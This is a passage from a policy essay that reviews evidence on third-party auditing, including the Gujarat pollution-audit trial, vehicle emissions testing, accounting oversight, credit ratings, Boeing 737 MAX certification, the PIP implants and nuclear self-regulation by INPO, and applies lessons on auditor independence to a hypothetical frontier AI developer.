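Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all told them beforehand that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. Industry sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that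 the regulator did nothing with them, but lost.

The regulator and the researchers tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and most of them were textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
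2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

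Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, to measure how honest ordinary audits were. The clearest results are for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the surprise visits found that 59% did.

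| Measure, late in the second year | Plant picks and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of readings for all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the backcheck readings did not. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up numbers and choosing ones that would not attract attention. If plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or officials had set the limit where most plants could meet it, the backcheck readings would have clustered there too.

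The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once, so better auditors replacing worse ones cannot explain the change. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the backcheck readings, found a difference in the same direction, but it used far less data and the result could be due to chance.

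The effect on pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups and found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants. Nearly all of it was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell by almost half, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

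The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% when a plant exceeded it by less than half. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. An accurate report could therefore be very expensive for a very dirty plant, but the same report might have changed nothing under a weaker regulator.

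### One package

The Gujarat trial tested its audit reforms together. From the start, every plant under the new system had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid centrally and subject to backchecks. The experiment therefore cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without backchecks, or central payment without random assignment.

The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep shopping for a lenient one. Backchecks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient, since they would still want plants to rehire them. Random assignment at the old price would leave honest auditors working at a loss. Auditors who received higher pay without monitoring could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to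 the plant.

Two findings hint at the separate effects. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling through the first year. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that January. Auditors with a recent backcheck also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that somebody might check them there too.

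So the trial gives no direct support to an AI assessment fund that has no backchecks, or to a licensing scheme that has backchecks but lets developers choose their auditor. It also did not test a fund that the audited companies pay for, since the researchers raised the money themselves. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over a longer period, for example if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

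Gujarat permanently adopted the main parts of the trial. 3ie, a non-profit that supported it, dates the reform to 23 January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose, and plants pay a fixed price. The permanent system is closer to a compulsory levy than the trial was, but the 80% figure comes from the trial.

### Competition for lenient tests

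New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and lets drivers choose among them. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. The test fee is small compared with what a loyal customer spends on repairs and servicing, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

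*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The tests read a car's onboard computer and are harder to cheat on than tailpipe tests, but a mechanic can erase the stored faults just before the inspection. The study compared pass rates at stations with more and fewer rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for neighbourhood.

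Each extra rival was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Because only 7% of cars fail, this is equivalent to passing slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect shrank with each additional rival but continued up to the sixth.

Testing stations were not located at random, so areas with many stations might differ in some way that the data don't capture. Bennett and colleagues have a good check on this in the 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations, which needed customers most, were more lenient under competition than established ones.

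New York did punish stations for cheating. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Leniency might have been much worse without this enforcement, but a credible threat of losing a licence did not eliminate it. This should concern supporters of licensed private auditors for AI, who rely heavily on the same threat. The garages' behaviour also suggests that a fixed fee offers little protection if clients still choose their auditor, because auditors may then compete by offering favourable results.

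### Who audits the factory

Large brands often have auditors check their suppliers' factories against a code of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. Sometimes the brand pays, and sometimes the supplier does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what influences the number of violations that auditors report. As Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) summarise the work, it covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when

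- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
- the team had been to that supplier before;
- the team had less experience or less training;
- everyone on the team was male.

The result on payment fits the Gujarat findings, but it is weaker evidence. There was no backcheck, so a short list of violations could mean either that the auditor was lenient or that the factory was good. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run. The result on returning teams is ambiguous in the same way, since a factory may have fixed the problems that the team found last time.

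Returning teams reported fewer problems at factories. This matters for AI because people who favour long relationships say that an auditor needs years to understand a developer. If familiarity mainly made auditors better at finding problems, we might expect returning teams to report more of them, at least until the factory improved. The finding does not refute the claim that auditors need time to learn, but it supports rotating the individuals on a team even where the audit firm stays.

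The findings on training and team composition count against theories in which only money matters. Two auditors with the same contract can produce quite different reports. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier account of the research, describes experienced, highly trained auditors and teams that included women as the most stringent. It is harder to explain why all-male teams reported less, and the same pattern may not hold among people who test AI models.

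Factories do not necessarily improve when auditors report more violations. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) started from doubts about whether the codes and monitoring that companies adopt to protect their reputations raise labour standards at all. They then looked for the conditions in which these measures are more likely to do so.

### Auditors who believe what they write

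A Gujarat auditor who reported a reading without taking a sample knew that the number was false, but many biased auditors may not realise that their findings are wrong. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), written after a series of American accounting scandals, proposes a theory of "moral seduction", according to which professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An auditor who depends on Larkfield might interpret an ambiguous test of L4 in the company's favour and sincerely think the interpretation fair.

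The laboratory study *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people's judgements shifted easily when they had a tie to someone with a stake in the answer. The shift persisted even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were also consistent with their public ones, which suggests that they believed their biased assessments and were not just pleasing a client.

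If auditors do not notice their own bias, a bigger penalty for leniency cannot deter it. An auditor can weigh the penalty against lost fees only if it knows it is being lenient. Cutting the tie to the client might still work, since the tie causes the bias.

The Gujarat study is only a partial test of this idea. The same firms reported differently under the two systems, so incentives clearly affected their misreporting, but much of it was deliberate fabrication. Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce a career, a professional reputation or a licence, any of which might restrain a real auditor, or years of fees, which might have the opposite effect.

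Nelson criticised the 2006 theory and, by his opponents' account, argued that people should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. The Gujarat trial, which started three years later, supports the reformers on the narrow question of whether new incentives can make audits more accurate, but it doesn't settle what to do in a profession where most errors are matters of judgement.

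### Inspecting the auditors

American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected those firms' work. Studies of its inspections therefore examine a more modest reform than Gujarat's, one that adds inspection by a public body without changing who pays the auditor.

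The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, including foreign auditors, but some foreign governments do not let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection did better audits, judged by signs such as warnings that a client might not survive and reports of weak internal controls. This held in countries with and without their own audit regulator. Lamoreaux describes the result as an association, and governments that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect auditing.

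Inspection seems to improve work that the inspectors never look at. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied non-US auditors' clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. Audits of these companies also improved after the audit firm's first inspection, by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. Similarly, the Gujarat auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants after a recent backcheck.

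DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Such audits are perhaps the nearest financial equivalent to auditing a developer's safety practices. They conclude that PCAOB inspections improved the audits by prompting audit firms to fix deficiencies in their work.

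The improvement came despite good reasons to expect inspections to fail. DeFond and Lennox point out that the board does not choose the audits it inspects at random, so the faults it finds may not be typical of the firm. Audit firms may also resist fixing these faults, because more thorough work raises fees and leads to more adverse opinions, both of which make clients more likely to dismiss the auditor. The result suggests that public inspection can do some good even while clients can dismiss their auditors, but not that it does as much good as removing that power.

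### From chimneys to catastrophic risk

Gujarat's backchecks worked because a second team could visit the same chimney with the same equipment and compare its reading with a legal limit. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. A backchecker can rerun a test on the same version of L4, confirm that customers receive that version, or read the minutes to see whether executives saw the results before they approved the release. But the auditor's most important conclusion may be that L4 is unlikely to help cause a catastrophe, and a backchecker has nothing to measure that against and can only offer another expert opinion.

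A contradiction by a backcheck can be much stronger evidence of leniency on a repeatable test than on a judgement about catastrophic risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one auditor in ten is lenient. On a repeatable test, backchecks contradict honest auditors 2% of the time and lenient ones 75% of the time. A contradicted auditor then has about an 81% chance of being lenient, which is a reasonable basis for an investigation. On a judgement about catastrophic risk, honest experts might contradict each other 40% of the time, and a backchecker might contradict a lenient auditor 60% of the time. A contradicted auditor then has only about a 14% chance of being lenient, so a regulator that punished auditors on that basis would mostly punish honest ones.

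In principle, repeated checks would make leniency easier to detect. Gujarat's accuracy scores averaged many readings across nine pollutants, which made consistent bias easier to distinguish from noise. With the 40% and 60% figures, a regulator would need roughly 40 backchecks of one auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting leniency and a 5% chance of a false accusation. An auditor with three or four frontier developers as clients might not complete 40 audits in a decade.

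Accuracy bonuses are the incentive that transfers least well to AI auditing. They reward careful measuring when an auditor's result is compared with a second measurement, but if it is compared with another expert's opinion, they reward guessing what that expert will say. An auditor who saw a danger that everyone else had missed would then lose money by reporting it. If regulators use such bonuses in AI, they should limit them to questions that have a right answer.

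Random assignment and separate payment transfer better because they remove a reason for leniency even when nobody knows the right answer or could detect the leniency. The case for them may be stronger where judgement matters more, since auditors in Gujarat misreported numbers that anyone with the right equipment could check, and an opinion about catastrophic risk leaves far more room for bias. The size of the effect does not transfer, because Gujarat's audits were so cheap that auditors could hardly afford to do them honestly, while many AI evaluators chose their work because they worry about the risks. Duflo and colleagues say that their results may not apply in other sectors, and suggest that complex audits may need assignments longer than a year.

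The evidence from vehicle tests gives good reason to expect that auditors who compete for developers' business will feel pressure to be lenient. But the New York figures came from thousands of garages with millions of customers, whereas AI has few qualified auditors. A developer may therefore find a strict auditor harder to replace, though losing a client would also cost the auditor far more than losing a driver costs a garage.

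The accounting studies probably offer the best model for checking auditors' judgements. An inspector can find out whether L4's auditor interviewed the engineers who objected to the release, tested the version with fewer safeguards, or dropped a finding after a call from Larkfield, even without knowing the true probability of a catastrophe. Such inspections can expose careless or dishonest work, but two careful auditors who share a mistaken assumption would both pass.

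The Gujarat study's finding about pollution applies to AI only if a regulator acts on what auditors report. The dirtiest mills reduced their pollution under a regulator that regularly cut off factories' power. If an honest report that L4 is dangerous went to an office that could not restrict the model or fine the company, Larkfield would have much less reason to change its plans.

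## Case histories from finance, aviation, medical devices and nuclear power

Experiments such as the one in Gujarat can measure how often auditors mislead, but they rarely show who knew what inside an organisation. Inquiries after disasters often do, because investigators obtain emails and question witnesses. Four failures are unusually well documented: Enron's accounts, the credit ratings of mortgage securities, the Boeing 737 MAX and the PIP breast implants. The main counter-example is the US nuclear industry, where companies have inspected one another since 1979 with apparent success.

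### Enron's auditor

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, a few weeks after admitting that it had overstated four years of profits by nearly $600 million. Federal law required an independent audit, a private body wrote the accounting standards, and the auditor Arthur Andersen checked Enron's figures against them. Enron chose Andersen and paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for work other than the audit. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so in places it was checking its own work.

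Enron hid losses and debt in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. In February 2002, a committee of Enron's board led by the law dean William Powers reported that Enron's auditor, Andersen, had earned $5.7 million for advice on some of these deals, on top of its audit fees, and had then approved the resulting accounts. The committee concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties and should have warned the directors about weak controls. The directors had an interest in blaming their auditor, and a Senate subcommittee later put much of the blame on the directors. Carl Bass, who belonged to the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had disputed Enron's treatment of several deals. Andersen took him off Enron matters in early 2001 after Enron complained.

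When Enron filed for bankruptcy, nobody outside the accounting profession was inspecting auditors. The large firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report about a month later.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, had independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers, and made the lead partner on each audit step down after five years. It also created the PCAOB to provide the oversight that peer review had not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, appoints the board's members, and a compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds it. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The board keeps its findings about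 faults in a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year.

Congress thus dealt with auditors also working as consultants but left most of their dependence on their clients in place. The reform has largely held, and the PCAOB's inspections seem to have improved audits. But inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although they pick many of those audits because they look risky. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and in 2019 paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.

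Andersen's fate shows how hard it is to set a sensible penalty. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then, Scholl notes, Andersen's customers had abandoned it. At the other extreme, he cites a fine of only $745,000 for the accounting firm that audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange.

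### Ratings that regulators relied on

Credit rating agencies had more public authority than any auditor. The SEC formally recognised certain agencies, and federal rules limited some financial institutions to buying securities that those agencies rated as investment grade. The government relied on these private companies to judge what was safe but hardly supervised how they did it. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issued about 98% of all ratings by some accounts, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a Senate subcommittee led by Carl Levin and Tom Coburn.

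Before 2008, Wall Street banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to rate them. Banks that disliked a rating could take their business to another agency, a problem economists have modelled as ratings shopping. Levin and Coburn's investigators attributed the inflated ratings at Moody's and S&P to the drive for market share, pressure from the banks, inaccurate models and too few staff. Courthouse News reported that the agencies' revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007. In July 2007 the agencies downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage securities at once, and more than 90% of the top ratings they had given to subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 eventually fell to junk.

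People disagree about how much of this to blame on payment by the issuer. Mary Schapiro told senators in 2009, shortly before they confirmed her as head of the SEC, that it was "really at the heart of the conflict problem", in an exchange that the think tank Demos reprinted. *Ratings Reform* (2011) gives equal weight to two other causes, the agencies' shared oligopoly and their virtual immunity from lawsuits. The Senate investigators also found that the data behind the agencies' faulty models were inadequate for predicting how risky mortgages would behave. An agency paid by investors might therefore have made some of the same mistakes, but it would have had less reason to keep using a model that suited the banks.

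The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and set up an office in the SEC to examine each rating agency every year. The Senate had voted for the most ambitious proposal, a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured securities, much as Gujarat later assigned auditors to factories. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never adopted such a system.

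Congress also exposed the agencies to greater liability for ratings quoted in the documents that issuers give investors, but this reform lasted only days. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, the market for some securities stalled, and SEC staff waived the requirement that issuers include the ratings. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their pre-crisis ratings, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

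### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety rules for American aircraft and must approve each new design. It has never had enough staff to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking to qualified people at the manufacturers. Under the system in force since 2009, Boeing appoints, pays and supervises these people, even though they represent the FAA when they check a design.

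Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS and had designed it to act on data from a single sensor. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

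The FAA intended to delegate routine, low-risk checks and keep new or safety-critical features for itself. In 2013, it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, but later handed those over too. About 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing representatives across all of Boeing's programmes.

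In 2016, one of the representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. He was not required to tell the FAA, and he did not. Under the older system, representatives had dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, but by then Boeing managers stood between them. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded reported potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

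Boeing also had no legal duty to tell the FAA or the airlines that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules, which the House Committee took as evidence that the rules were flawed.

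Having the FAA do all the work itself might not have solved the problem, because the House investigators also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, over the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer, but the result is consistent with the documents. The committee called the problem "regulatory capture". A panel appointed by the transportation secretary viewed delegation more favorably and recommended improving the system instead of replacing it.

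In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work. It gave those individuals direct access to FAA advisers and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them. It also restricted the delegation of critical safety assessments until the FAA had checked the assumptions about pilot behaviour in those assessments.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final sign-off on each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Officials tried to return this power in 2023. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that officials had used no objective criteria and had relied on three inspections for the 787. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because Boeing had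 delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

Boeing got the power back in stages. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates in alternate weeks for some aircraft. Their findings on quality were comparable over eight months, and from 20 July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The alternating weeks were a sensible trial, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results. The trial also covered only finished aircraft of an approved design, so it could not test whether Boeing's staff would now report a dangerous assumption in a new design.

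The practical argument for delegation is strong. View from the Wing puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more, and argues that the FAA could never reproduce that expertise. But the MAX case suggests that an agency that delegates most of the checking needs to know enough to recognise which checks it should have kept.

### A certificate for breast implants

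Under European law in the 2000s, a manufacturer needed a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private firm that a national government had approved, to sell breast implants. The manufacturer chose and paid the firm. National authorities monitored products already on the market but did not approve implants before sale.

The French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It reviewed PIP's quality system and design documents but never looked at its business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP was meanwhile filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone, and staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. The French medicines authority discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants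 were rupturing. By then, PIP had sold implants to several hundred thousand women around the world.

A US Food and Drug Administration inspector had already found serious manufacturing faults at PIP's factory in 2000, when the company was seeking to sell saline-filled implants in America. The agency sent PIP a warning letter, but European women continued to receive the company's silicone implants for another ten years. The American findings concerned a different product, so they would not have exposed the silicone fraud by themselves, but they were a good reason to look more closely.

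PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. It was much harder to decide whether TÜV owed the women anything, because its contract was with PIP. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have noticed that PIP was not using medical silicone if it had read the company's delivery notes and invoices. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But it must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court also held that the rules exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a negligent certifier must compensate them.

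National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but accepted in another PIP case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in 2015. The country's highest court quashed the appeal court's decision in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. More than a decade after the fraud came to light, some women were therefore still waiting to learn whether the firm that had certified their implants had owed them a duty of care.

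The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples. To discourage manufacturers from shopping around for a lenient certifier, it allows them to apply to only one notified body at a time for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier refusals. A notified body must also tell the others if an applicant withdraws. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body. Once the stricter rules applied, there were too few notified bodies to do the work, and in 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

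### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, sets legal requirements, licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO writes more demanding standards of good practice and monitors plants' data. It also sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to watch how each plant runs, then grades the plant and gives the results to the utility's chief executive. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

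In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describing inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The United States has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive told him that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so advice that makes a plant safer can also save utilities money.

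Self-regulation in nuclear power could easily have led companies to excuse each other, as accounting firms did under peer review. It didn't, mainly because nuclear operators suffer from each other's failures. Another Three Mile Island would have exposed every nuclear utility to angry voters and stricter rules, whereas Deloitte and Andersen's other rivals gained clients when Andersen collapsed. Rees named *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of the industry's transformation, after this shared risk, and described in it a "surprising success of self-regulation".

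Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the plant's own liability cover, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute what the NRC calls "retrospective premiums". The limit is now about $158 million per reactor for each accident, or roughly $15 billion across some 95 reactors. A utility in Georgia therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully a utility in Ohio trains its operators. But the law also caps what the industry has to pay, so for the very worst accidents the financial incentive is much smaller than the damage.

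A separate industry insurer covers damage to the plants themselves, and insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a writer who supports nuclear power and is scornful of the NRC, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, plants have little choice but to join, although membership is formally voluntary.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that operators can admit mistakes without publicity. Critics consider this secrecy a serious fault. In the 1980s, an anti-nuclear group sued to obtain reports that INPO had shared with the NRC. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992, reasoning that the government could withhold information that a company supplied voluntarily and did not normally publish. In Bovens's terms, each plant answers to a forum of executives from other utilities,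 which excludes people who live near the plants.

INPO has also relied on the regulator's authority. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it criticised the management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the two most senior executives left. The board heeded INPO's private criticism only after the NRC's shutdown had begun costing the company money every day.

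In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the company's costs had influenced that decision.

INPO's contribution to the industry's record is hard to separate from other causes, because the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same period. Even INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

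The balance between the two bodies is now shifting. Nieh has defended plans to reduce NRC inspections partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture is strong, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, has asked for less burdensome oversight. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, defended the NRC's engineering inspections, telling the agency that independent regulation is the public's most reliable protection against ageing reactors and shrinking maintenance budgets. The NRC and INPO also work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which describes the country's nuclear safety to other governments. If INPO's effectiveness depends partly on the NRC, cutting NRC inspections because INPO is effective could unintentionally weaken both.

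New companies may also undermine the sense of shared fate. Camacho found that only one of nine firms in a federal programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers in April 2026, although some others were considering joining. A start-up that has never run a reactor has not seen the savings and may regard INPO as needless bureaucracy, but an accident at its plant would still hurt every other operator.

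### What the failures have in common

In at least two of the four failures, a competent person working for the checking body saw the problem early. Bass objected to Enron's accounting from inside Andersen, and Boeing's representative questioned MCAS while acting for the FAA. Neither man had a route to an outside body that could act on his objection, so more expertise would not have helped much. A duty to report serious disagreements to the regulator might have helped more than another layer of review.

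The checkers also tended to assess something narrower than what the public cared about. TÜV reviewed PIP's quality system, while patients wanted to know what was in the implants. The rating agencies based their models on how mortgages had behaved in the past. Boeing and the FAA could both describe a dangerous aircraft as compliant. A certificate or rating hides this difference because the people who rely on it see the result without seeing what was assessed.

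After each failure, governments added supervision, disclosure or unannounced inspections, but the company being checked still paid for the check or employed the people who did it. The reforms that would have changed this, such as assigning rating agencies to securities, were dropped before they took effect. This may be because regulated companies lobby hardest against such reforms, and also because governments would have had to provide the money and staff themselves, as Europe's shortage of notified bodies suggests.

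These cases cannot show how often private checking fails, because inquiries follow disasters and the thousands of audits and certificates that turned out to be right are not investigated. If private certifiers approved 900 products, public inspectors approved 100, and both made one disastrous mistake per 100 approvals, there would be nine private disasters and one public one, even though the two were equally reliable. In aviation, for example, delegation was compatible with an excellent safety record for years before the MAX crashes. Four US manufacturers performed about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, and American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. INPO has the opposite bias, because people study it for seeming to have worked.

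### How frontier AI differs

The nuclear case is the most attractive model for AI developers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute as saying that some parts of INPO must be transferable, though competitive issues vary between industries. In INPO's early years, most utilities sold power in separate territories at regulated prices, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. Frontier developers, however, compete for the same customers and staff. An inspector from one of Larkfield's rivals would learn how L4 works, and the rival might sell more of its own model if Larkfield then had to withdraw L4.

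A government could pass a law making developers share some of the cost of one another's catastrophes. If ten developers each had to pay up to $1 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them, each would want to know how the others train and protect their models. They would also have a reason to argue that an accident didn't count as a catastrophe, or to keep a near miss quiet. INPO's history suggests that such a scheme would need a regulator able to stop the worst member, especially since there are so few developers that each might hesitate to accuse a powerful competitor.

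Delegation is riskier when standards are immature. The FAA's principle is to delegate what is routine and keep what is new, which requires being able to tell the two apart. The principle failed over one piece of software in a type of aircraft that had flown for half a century. Almost everything about a new frontier model would count as new, so an AI regulator that followed the principle would have to keep most of the work and would need a large technical staff to do it.

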